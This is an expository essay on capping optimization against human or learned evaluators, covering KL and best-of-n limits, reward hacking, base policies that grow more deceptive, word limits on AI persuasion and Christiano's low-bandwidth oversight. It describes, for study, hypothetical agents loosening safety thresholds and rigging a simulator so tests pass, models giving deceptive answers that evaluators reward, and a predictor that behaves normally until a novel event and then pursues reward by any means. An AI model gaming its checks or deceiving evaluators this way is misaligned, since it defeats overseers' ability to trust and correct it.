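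Best-of-n also has a safety property that a KL cap lacks. It can only choose among answers sampled from the base policy, so the chance of a rare kind of answer is limited by how often the base policy gives it. If that probability is q, at least one such answer appears in a batch of n with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q of one in 10,000 and n = 16, best-of-n therefore returns one at most 0.16% of the time, however much evaluators like it. Reinforcement learning with a KL cap of 1.8 nats, the largest divergence that best-of-16 can produce, could give the same kind of answer 26% of the time. The cap applies to an average over all answers, so training can use nearly all of it to make one rare kind of answer more common and leave the rest of the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

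The chi-squared divergence is stricter than the KL divergence because it averages the probability ratios themselves (and subtracts one) instead of their logarithms. Best-of-16 has a chi-squared divergence of at most 7.3, and a cap at that value would limit the one-in-10,000 answer to a probability of 2.7%. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a study of robot controllers that plan with rewards learned from human preferences, cites a proof by Huang and colleagues that limiting the chi-squared divergence gives guarantees that limiting the KL divergence cannot.

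Developers also need to know how their training software calculates KL divergence. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model on legal questions with a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45, its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. A divergence of K nats can change the probability of any event by at most √(K/2). If the logged figure described whole answers, accuracy could differ by only about 8 percentage points between the two steps, so the fall would be hard to explain. The software may have averaged over the words in each answer, which makes the divergence of a long answer look hundreds of times smaller. The small test and the way the researchers generated the test answers could also have contributed to the mismatch. Anyone comparing the logged figure with a cap meant for whole answers would have concluded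 that training had barely changed the model.

### How far true reward rises before it falls

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how true reward rises and then falls as optimization pressure grows. Their proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and a 6-billion-parameter model stood in for people. They chose their best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the results when they tested it up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, the curve d(α − β ln d) fitted better, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. True reward began to fall later with larger proxies.

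In these experiments, a KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the base policy, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty, although the proxy reward was higher with it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

As optimization gets stronger, true reward can rise and then fall, but *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists three other possibilities for best-of-n and similar methods: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. The paper states that true reward never changes direction more than once. A more general theorem in *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this requires a further condition. Suppose we rank all the answers a model might give by score and plot average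 true reward against rank. The curve of true reward under best-of-n cannot change direction more often than this plot, but if the plot changes direction twice, the curve may too. If true reward rises with rank all the way to the top, best-of-n never does harm and needs no cap.

Strong selection depends almost entirely on the top of the ranking. At n = 64, nearly half of the answers that best-of-n keeps come from the top 1%. A flaw confined to the top 0.01% can change average quality at n = 16 by at most 0.16% of the quality scale, so a test at n = 16 would miss it, but it could start to matter once n reaches the thousands. Gui and colleagues warn against assuming that a rising curve will continue beyond the largest n tested.

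They also tested learned reward models on public sets of answers to checkable tasks, including mathematics, science questions and programming. True quality rarely declined among the top-ranked answers, and only in code generation. This is encouraging for modest selection, but with 32 answers per question, the test could not reveal flaws that matter only under stronger selection.

The methods that Khalaf and Gui propose for finding the right cap both need data on true quality. Developers can get such data for programs or mathematics by checking the answers automatically. Most work that needs human evaluators has no such check, so developers have to estimate the cap from the same judgments whose errors they want to avoid, or use a value from checkable tasks and hope that it carries over.

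### What more comparisons allow

If reward models go wrong because they were trained on too few human judgments, collecting more should allow a looser cap on optimization. How much looser depends on a limit that Aouad and colleagues derived. Under that limit, the gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

One term comes from how far the policy moves: if true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, moving K nats away from a policy that ignores quality can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K). The other term comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in this model, give no information about any others. At best, the developer can pick the highest-quality answer among those 2M, which lies about σ√(2 ln(2M)) above the average.

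With an ample budget, increasing the number of comparisons (M) 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the predicted gain by about 40%, because √(ln 300,000 / ln 600) is 1.40. Doubling the gain requires four times the logarithm, so M must be raised to roughly the fourth power, from 600 to about 130 billion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over this range. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its choices. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward and ln M explained 99.0%, so the results fit both almost equally well. If the gain were proportional to ln M, doubling it would take only the square of M, or 360,000 comparisons. Both versions imply steeply diminishing returns. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

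The formula suggests letting the KL cap grow with the logarithm of M. If every answer in the data is relevant to every prompt, a developer with 600 comparisons would set the cap near 6.4 nats, and one with 300,000 would set it near 12.6. On this view, the cap is a protection that grows slowly as the developer collects more comparisons.

However, more labels never correct the errors of the judge, a model whose judgments the experiment treats as correct. In the lease example, the developer already knows exactly what score evaluators would give every answer, as if M were infinite, and true quality still peaks at n = 5 or 6. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their work, since people may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. When evaluators are the main source of error, a cap that grows with M will eventually be too loose. Aouad and colleagues leave tests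 with human preferences to future work.

### Which errors a cap can contain

How well a cap contains evaluators' errors depends on how often very large errors occur and which answers they affect. Kwa and colleagues treat an output's score as its true quality plus an error. They call errors light-tailed if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks at least exponentially as x grows, as in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if it shrinks more slowly.

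Heavy-tailed scoring errors can make any cap on KL divergence from the base policy ineffective. Suppose errors larger than x occur with probability 1/x³. Outputs with errors above 1,000 then make up one in a billion of the base policy's outputs, and their average error is 1,500. Raising their share to 1% adds 15 points to the average score, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Raising the share of outputs with errors above one million to one in 100,000 adds the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. With still more extreme outputs, the divergence needed for the same gain approaches zero, so the average score can rise without limit under any cap. True quality hardly changes, because nearly all of the model's answers stay the same.

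Light-tailed errors leave much less room for this. If errors are normally distributed, a budget of K nats can raise the average error by at most √(2K) standard deviations, which is 0.55 for K = 0.15. Kwa and colleagues prove that if light-tailed errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty improves true quality indefinitely. A developer in this position hardly needs a cap and can set it almost anywhere.

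Errors are harder to contain when they depend on quality. In the lease example, the errors range only from −1 to +8, so they cannot have heavy tails. But the worst answer has the largest error, so strong selection produces lower quality than no selection. Gui and colleagues prove that this can happen even with normally distributed errors. If the errors vary most at one level of quality, extreme selection chooses answers of that level, even when it is the lowest.

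| Evaluators' errors | Effect of a tight cap | Effect of much more pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed and independent of quality | Limits a safe improvement | True quality keeps improving or levels off |
| Light-tailed but dependent on quality | Limits exploitation | True quality can fall below its starting point |
| Heavy-tailed | Scores can still rise without limit | True quality can return to its starting point |

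Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that would score unusually high. Using the best one 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points. They suggest that Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall because the reward model's errors depended on the quality of the text.

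The same is probably true of human evaluators. On a rating scale from 0 to 10, no error can exceed ten points, so the errors can't have heavy tails. Scores derived from comparisons have no such limit, because the Bradley–Terry formula keeps raising the score of an answer that wins every time. Developers can cap the reward, but evaluators can still give bad answers the highest marks.

A tight cap on optimization can fail even against dependent, light-tailed errors if they lie close to what the model already does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a small model whose probabilities can all be calculated exactly. Under best-of-n, true reward rose from 0.31 to 0.68, then fell towards 0.10. A more limited method, which could shift behaviour in only one direction and by a set amount, finished at 0.60, but it finished at 0.04 with a different proxy whose error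 lay in that direction. The developer therefore has to know roughly where the errors are, as well as how far the model has moved.

### How much a safe objective would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent needs a cap because an objective fixed in advance is unlikely to contain enough information to be safe. In the paper's example, an AI agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for preventing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent could therefore loosen the thresholds, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The designers can forbid this once they think of it, but they cannot list every such strategy beforehand.

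Their first theorem puts a lower limit on the information about true reward that the proxy must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [s log₂(s/v) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − v))].

Here s is the lowest average true reward that counts as safe, and v is the true reward a capable agent would achieve by maximizing an objective unrelated to human wishes, plus half a standard deviation. The theorem concerns cases where v is close to zero, because rearranging the world for an arbitrary purpose usually turns out badly. The highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, is p.

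With s = 0.5 and v = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. One comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so a proxy built from comparisons alone would need at least 4 million of them. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers for a long-running coding agent. Specifying a single outcome, meaning everything the agent will observe, might take terabytes, and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

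The factor 1/p appears because the designers do not know in advance which outcomes will be possible. It is as if all outcomes were sorted at random into a million boxes and the agent could open only one. The agent finds out which box it can open, but the designers have to write the objective before then. They must therefore identify a good outcome in every box, which takes about 4 bits per box.

This reasoning assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. It also assumes that knowing which outcomes are possible gives no information about how good they are. For a model that answers a million equally likely questions, the first assumption means that evaluators have to teach it each question separately. But real reward models generalize. If the questions fell into a thousand equally common topics, and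 judgments carried over perfectly within each topic, a second theorem in the paper would require only about 4,000 bits.

Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalization helps this much. In the case they consider, whenever one outcome in a group of similar outcomes is possible, all the others are too, so grouping them leaves p unchanged. But that case doesn't cover the question-answering model, which cannot answer a question about one lease with an answer about another. A reward model built from a pretrained language model has also learned a lot about human wishes from ordinary text, so evaluators don't have to supply every bit. The theorem is most worrying for agents that act for a long time in situations unlike any their designers have considered. It is a weak reason to think that ordinary answers need billions of comparisons.

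Their third theorem supports capping optimization. No matter how few bits of information the designers provide, optimizing some proxy by some positive amount gives a better result than the best policy chosen without information. The theorem requires only that some policies that look equally good in advance are actually better than others. A little selection also helps in the lease example, even though the proxy is poor.

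The theorem does not show that developers have a margin. Marklund and colleagues compare their no-information baseline to a randomly initialized neural network, which is harmless but useless. Beating that baseline is much easier than building a product people want. The theorem provides no way to find a suitable amount of optimization pressure, and it assumes that the objective never changes. Marklund and colleagues recommend studying agents that keep learning what people want after training starts, which would avoid that assumption.

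### A fixed cap and a changing base policy

KL divergence is measured relative to a base policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that training with a KL penalty reweights that policy's outputs. The optimized model can frequently do anything the base policy does frequently, with little KL divergence. A developer who applies last year's KL cap to a new model therefore allows the same amount of change from a different starting point.

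If evaluators give their highest score to a certain kind of deceptive answer, best-of-n selects one whenever one is among the n samples. The table shows how often this happens as the base policy produces such answers more frequently.

| Share of deceptive answers in the base policy | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 23% |
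| 1 in 100 | 3.9% | 15% | 47% | 92% |

At n = 16, the KL divergence is at most 1.8 nats in every row, but the chance of keeping a deceptive answer rises from 0.16% in the first row to about 15% in the last. A developer who tolerates deceptive answers 5% of the time could use n = 512 with the first base policy but only n = 5 with the last, so the highest acceptable KL cap falls from 5.2 nats to 0.8. If more than 5% of the base policy's outputs are deceptive, no cap can meet the standard, because the model fails it even without selection.

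Repeated training can produce this change even if the underlying model never improves. Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate its own best-of-16 answers, then repeats the process twice, each time starting from the newly trained model. If the imitation is perfect and the scoring stays the same, the result is equivalent to best-of-4,096 from the original model. Deceptive answers rise from 0.01% to 34%, even though each round stays within the cap. To prevent this, the developer has to apply the cap to the total divergence from the original model across all rounds.

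Better base policies also need less optimization, which can preserve some margin. Suppose an improved lease model gives vague answers 20% of the time, correct ones 75% and confident wrong ones 5%. True quality peaks at n = 2 instead of n = 5, but a single answer averages 6.9. If the product needs 6.5, the improved model requires no selection, whereas the old model needed n = 3. The margin shrinks from about 0.4 nats to 0.2. If the developer wants the improved model to reach 7.5, there is no margin, because its true quality peaks at 7.2.

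The best experimental evidence for a fixed cap comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that true reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for a smaller and a larger policy. The larger policy also gained less from optimization because it started from better answers. But both policies had learned from the same human demonstrations, and Gao and colleagues suggest that the larger one may simply have imitated the demonstrations more accurately. In that case, the share of answers that could fool the reward model need not have grown with model size. They also considered their models too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves relating true reward to KL divergence might not hold for models that can.

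A fixed cap on optimization for approval will keep working only if convincing false answers do not become much more common in models before that optimization. More capable models make fewer mistakes, so these answers could become rarer, and developers could then loosen the cap. But if they become steadily more common, a fixed cap only delays the failure, and tightening it helps only until even the unoptimized model gives too many of them.

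Developers can find out which is happening only by checking base outputs for deception, and rare deception is hard to rule out. If a thousand carefully checked answers contain no deceptive ones, the true share could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At n = 256, that share would mean keeping a deceptive answer 54% of the time.

A developer could instead measure every new model against one old, trusted model, so that the starting point never moves. But the cap would then restrict improvements as well. If the old model gave an answer once in a million attempts, a new model that gave it every time would diverge from the old one by 13.8 nats, whether the answer was a correct proof or a skilful deception.

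Even a base policy that imitates trustworthy people may not be a safe starting point. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an ideal predictor that has learned from such people. In a situation unlike anything in its data, the predictor cannot be certain what they would do, so it gives some probability to many things they would never do, with simple behaviours getting the most. One such behaviour is to act normally until some new kind of event occurs and then pursue reward by any means. If describing this behaviour takes 20 extra bits of program, adopting it adds at most 20 bits (13.9 nats) of KL divergence over the model's whole lifetime. A cap of 1.8 nats per answer allows that much after eight answers.

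More data on trustworthy behaviour hardly helps, because simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen, which determines the safe cap, grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The proof concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build, and it matters only if a model can recognize and carry out the harmful strategy. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues considered existing systems too weak to show the failure precisely. However, a language model they trained with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic. They propose a base policy that asks people for help when it is unsure what they would do, but they had no practical way to test it.

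## Limiting how much a model can say to its evaluators

A word limit applies to every answer, however the model learned to write it. This is an advantage over a KL cap, which restricts deception less as the base policy grows more deceptive. The hope is that even a very skilled persuader can do little harm in a few words. The best test of this is the experiments in which AI systems competed against champion debaters.

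### AI systems against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, people discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, typically for about 14 minutes. They weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

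The human persuaders ranged from ordinary crowd workers to professionals. The researchers found 87 talented amateurs by running a three-week tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and the 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. Forty-three of the debaters later returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI system that had beaten them, saw how much each of their conversations had changed opinions, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place.

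| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead over uncoached debaters depends on how the researchers pool the data. Within the debaters' own experiment, it was 6.0 points. Coaching therefore appears to have closed about a third of the gap, though the debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The most persuasive human, a coached debater, moved opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for AI.

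In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, 2,782 people rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Fading hardly protects evaluators, though it matters a great deal for elections. An evaluator gives a verdict soon after reading an answer, and training uses that verdict even if the evaluator would have changed it a month later.

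### Holding AI to human length and speed

In the second experiment, some people talked to an AI system that had to write at about the debaters' length and speed. The delay was easy to impose, because the software could simply hold back each reply, for 92 seconds on average. Length was harder, since the models only loosely obeyed a request for a certain number of words. The researchers therefore adjusted the request every day so that the average over the whole experiment would come out right. If E is the debaters' average length, p the share of conversations already collected and M the model's average so far, the next day's target was

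(E − pM) / (1 − p).

With E = 51, a model that averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations would get a target of 45. The final average was 55 words per message, compared with 294 without the limit.

Under these conditions, AI and the coached debaters tied, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Unconstrained AI beat the constrained version by 4.2 points.

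The limit cut the AI's output from roughly 1,900 words per conversation to 350, but the AI still moved opinion by nearly ten points, about 70% as far as it did without the limit. This brought it down to the level of the best humans in the study, but a champion debater arguing for a bad answer would already be a serious problem for an evaluator.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the limit worked by reducing the number of factual claims the AI made. Unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and constrained AI about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped persuade people too. People who talked to the constrained AI rated both the strength of its arguments and how much they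 had learned about 12 points lower, but rated their enjoyment only 6 points lower. People failed to notice when a partner made things up, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling they had learned a lot as accurate claims were.

The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. Judging from the reported gains, the debaters made about three claims per conversation before coaching and between four and five afterwards. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Since uncoached debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points with about three claims, a somewhat tighter limit on the AI might also leave most of its persuasive effect.

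Telling models to persuade by giving information does not help them all equally. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared this instruction with simply telling models to persuade. It made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4's persuasiveness, but it cut GPT-4.1's effect on the share of people taking its side from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7.

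The throttling test also changed message length and speed together. Long messages that arrive instantly leave little time to think of objections, so the 92-second delay may explain part of the result. A developer who copied only the word limit could get a weaker result.

### Judgments that have a right answer

Policy attitudes are a poor model of an evaluator's task, because nobody can mark an opinion on immigration as correct. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used quiz questions instead. People earned money for choosing the right one of two answers, while a human or an AI system tried to persuade them over chat to choose a particular one. Only the persuader knew whether that answer was right. The rules banned web searches.

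| Persuader | Average words per question | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 14 | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70 | 82.4% | 55.1% |

When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Claude spread its 70 words over a little more than two messages of about 30 words each, well below the 55 words per message in the throttling test. A word limit that removes AI's advantage in a political discussion can therefore still leave people badly misled about facts.

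The length of a model's messages may matter less than how confident they sound. When Liu and colleagues analyzed several features of the chats together, the number of words did not significantly explain Claude's lead over humans, but its use of words such as "completely" and "totally" did. A length limit would hardly restrict the use of such words. The political experiments don't support this explanation, because the AI used fewer of these words there than its human rivals did. How AI persuades may depend on the task, so a limit designed for one kind of judgment could fail on another.

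The quiz also suggests what a developer loses by not letting a model argue to its evaluators. Claude raised people's accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. At those rates, people would do better with Claude's arguments than alone if it argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time. Most useful models are right more often than that. But training that rewards approval can make a model right less often, and evaluators may not notice when it falls below that level.

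A model can also give its verdict without arguing for it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from a table of facts whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

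The explanations made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Limiting the model to a bare verdict would therefore have made little difference to accuracy in this experiment. But the explanations only interpreted facts that people could already see. Removing an explanation would do much more harm if it pointed the reader to the decisive clause in a 40-page lease.

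### Why fewer bits leave less room for persuasion

A yes-or-no answer can take only two forms, so it carries at most one bit. If a model chose every word freely from a vocabulary of 10,000, each word would carry 13.3 bits. A 55-word message would then carry about 730 bits, and a 294-word message about 3,900. Real English is more predictable, so the true figures are lower, but a longer message can still take many more forms.

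The number of possible messages, M, matters because the most a persuader can do is send whichever message affects the evaluator most. When there are only two, developers can show both to evaluators and measure the effect of each. No persuader, however skilled, can then do better than the stronger of the two. With more messages to choose from, the strongest is likely to be more extreme. If their effects are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the strongest of M messages has an average effect of at most

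s√(2 ln M)

above the mean. This is the same limit as for normally distributed errors under a KL cap, because always sending one particular message out of M equally likely ones takes ln M nats.

Since ln M is proportional to the length of the message, the limit on persuasion grows with the square root of length. A message of 294 words is more than five times as long as one of 55, but its limit is only 2.3 times as high. To halve the limit, a developer has to cut the message to a quarter of its length. The formula is only a rough guide, because no model can try every possible message and the effects surely stop following a normal distribution long before the extremes. But it helps explain why severe cuts in length might produce only moderate cuts in persuasion.

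A model limited to one bit can still mislead an evaluator about a yes-or-no question. If the evaluator trusts the model and asks whether a lease allows pets, the model can deceive them by answering "yes" when it doesn't. The limit prevents the model from winning trust by argument, but the model can still abuse trust that the evaluator already has.

### Messages small enough to check for attacks

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano took the idea of a narrow channel much further in *Universality and security amplification*. The essay is about people who supervise an AI system by answering questions. Christiano calls a sequence of messages an attack if it makes one of these people stop cooperating, for example by giving a clever argument for sabotaging the work. Adding more people doesn't help if the same argument would corrupt all of them.

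Security amplification means combining people into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. The group splits a question repeatedly until the pieces are too simple to divide further. Each person, called a low-bandwidth overseer, sees only a small piece and passes on other information without reading it. Developers check beforehand that no message simple enough to reach a person is an attack. The group can then become a member of a larger group, and Christiano hopes that each round of grouping makes the simplest successful attack more complex, until no feasible attack is left.

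For this to work, the pieces must be simpler than the question they came from. Christiano provisionally defines a question's complexity as −log μ, where μ is the probability that a certain random process would produce it. Half the time, this process generates a random question, splits it into N pieces and picks one. If N is 16, the probability of getting a given piece of a question this way is 1/32 of the question's own probability. The piece is sure to be simpler only if it could have come from more than 32 equally likely questions, so splitting must discard about five bits of information. "Does clause 7 mention a fee?" easily meets this condition, because it could have come from thousands of questions about leases. Christiano expects a better definition is possible.

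The safety check depends on the number of possible inputs. Christiano is fairly confident that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, fairly sure that 10³⁰ would be unsafe, and undecided about the numbers in between. He estimates that ten people could invent and test about two million questions a year, and that a deliberate search would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. At those rates, the team would need between 18 days and five years to do the equivalent of 10⁸ random tests, and at least 5 × 10²⁰ years to do the equivalent of 10³⁰.

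Choosing one of 10⁸ possible messages takes about 27 bits, or two words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Choosing one of 10³⁰ takes about 100 bits, or seven and a half words. The throttling test's 55-word limit is far above this range. Even with only ten sensible choices for each word, the model could write 10⁵⁵ different messages, so nobody could check them all.

Within the checkable range, developers could record a person's response to every possible input in a table and use the table in place of the person. A superhuman persuader could choose which entries to use but could not change them, so if every entry is sound, they all stay sound however capable the model becomes. Among proposals for human evaluation, this comes closest to a fixed protection that works at every level of capability.

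The main difficulty is that an evaluator can approve bad work without having been attacked in Christiano's sense. An evaluator who sincerely tries to help but misreads a clause is still cooperating. A check for attacks would not flag the mistake, and training would reward the answer that exploited it. Reliable feedback requires the responses in the table to be correct as well as cooperative, which is harder to establish.

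Steps that each look harmless can also combine to produce a bad result. In Christiano's example, a group asks what the user wants, then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. The group may end up pursuing a flawed account of the user's wishes as hard as it can. Christiano thinks people would need a better theory of such failures to avoid them.

Splitting up the work also loses abilities that people cannot explain in steps. A translator who never sees a whole sentence translates worse, and after enough splitting the group might know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss, provided that the group can learn to use outside expertise safely, but critics say the loss would make the method uncompetitive. *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* objects more broadly that no concrete version of the scheme seems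 to meet all its requirements at once.

### How small messages add up

A limit on each message does not limit the total over many messages. A sequence of 27 yes-or-no answers has more than 10⁸ possible forms, and a sequence of 100 has more than 10³⁰. An evaluator who remembers 100 one-bit answers has therefore received as many bits as a single input in the range that Christiano considers unsafe. A table of responses to single inputs would no longer describe that evaluator's behaviour, because the effect of each answer could depend on the earlier ones. Developers can prevent this by using a new evaluator for each judgment, but they would then lose what evaluators learn from experience.

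A model limited to yes-or-no answers is probably more likely to exploit an evaluator's trust than to spell out a message in its answers. Suppose an evaluator starts with no idea how reliable a model is, then checks 98 of its answers and finds them all correct. By Laplace's rule of succession, the evaluator should estimate a 99% chance that the next answer is correct. A model that behaved well on easy questions could then mislead this evaluator with a one-word answer.

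People can also learn to distrust a model. In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues found that Claude's advantage over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. After people had confidently resisted one of Claude's wrong answers, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. But Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so people had many chances to catch it. Evaluators would have far fewer chances to catch a model that misled them once in a thousand answers.

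Information also flows from the evaluators to the model. In earlier experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of the much larger GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the selection to make much difference.

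A word limit would not have stopped the reward model from learning what persuades people. And in RLHF, collecting people's reactions and training on them is the whole procedure. A million verdicts can supply up to a million bits of information, and 999 reliable ones are enough to find the most effective of a thousand phrasings. A strict length limit gives a model fewer ways to use what it has learned, but training can still draw on the whole record of past judgments.

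### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

If persuasion has a ceiling, protections would only need strengthening until they could withstand the best possible persuader. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues on 17 models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added 1.6 points of persuasion. The trend showed no sign of a ceiling, but each further gain of that size would take ten times as much computing power as the last.

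On that trend, a model would need about 440 times as much computing power to regain the 4.2 points it lost in the throttling test. But a model can also become more persuasive without getting bigger. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained the later one differently after the initial stage. One such update could nearly cancel the effect of the limit.

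A word limit might block much of that gain, though. The later GPT-4o was most persuasive when told to use facts, and it then made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, more than it could fit into short messages. The important question is therefore how persuasion grows under a fixed limit as models improve. Testing this directly would require repeating the throttling test with successive generations of models, which no one appears to have done.

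Studies of single messages are the nearest substitute. Bocconi University describes a comparison of models that each wrote a political argument of about 200 words. After the researchers adjusted for whether a model could write a clear and relevant argument, the relationship between model size and persuasion disappeared.

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are consistent with this. GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. The single messages must therefore have moved opinion by about 7.2 points for GPT-4o and 6.9 for GPT-4.5, so the larger model was no more persuasive at that length. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate experiments.

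This is the best evidence for a fixed word limit, because it suggests that persuasion within a short format may level off even while longer conversations become more persuasive. However, nobody had trained these models to persuade within 200 words, and training for approval under a word limit would push a model to find whatever works within that limit. The comparisons also involved political opinions, and on a technical question a model that knows more can construct a more plausible wrong answer without using more words.

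There are also general reasons to expect a limit to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite theories of communication with hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded. Measured persuasion also can't go past the end of a 100-point scale. But different people respond to different persuaders, so a system that could imitate the most effective one for each listener would outdo any single human persuader. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, expects AI to exceed the best human persuaders by a wide margin without needing anything like hypnosis or irresistible arguments.

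A ceiling on AI persuasion helps evaluators only if it is low enough. Claude's arguments for wrong answers had already brought quiz takers' accuracy close to chance, and later models could hardly lower it much further without getting most people to choose the wrong answer. If persuasion levelled off there, feedback on such questions would stop getting worse, but it would already be almost useless.

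### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Some researchers doubt that laboratory results on persuasion generalise well to ordinary life. A *Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between language models and humans, although interactive formats persuaded more than single messages. It covered older models, and newer ones do better, even against real advertising. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, conversations with AI raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 14. But the video lasted under a minute and the chatbots wrote about 600 words, so the comparison reflects differences in format as well as persuader.

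The strongest reason for doubt is that people outside an experiment don't have to listen. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will go on seeing little political news, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce at scale. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* reports that an earlier study by Chen, Kalla and others similarly found that language models did not yet offer much greater potential for mass persuasion, but that this could change if someone found a way to reach people at scale.

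In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) accepts that AI systems beat experts in short conversations but estimates that they are between the average person and the average professional at persuasion as a whole. Linch counts building relationships, negotiating and starting movements as persuasion. One reason for the estimate is that AI has had less visible influence on the world than the experiments would suggest. Linch also points out that the donation experiment involved fractions of a pound, so it provides little evidence about larger gifts.

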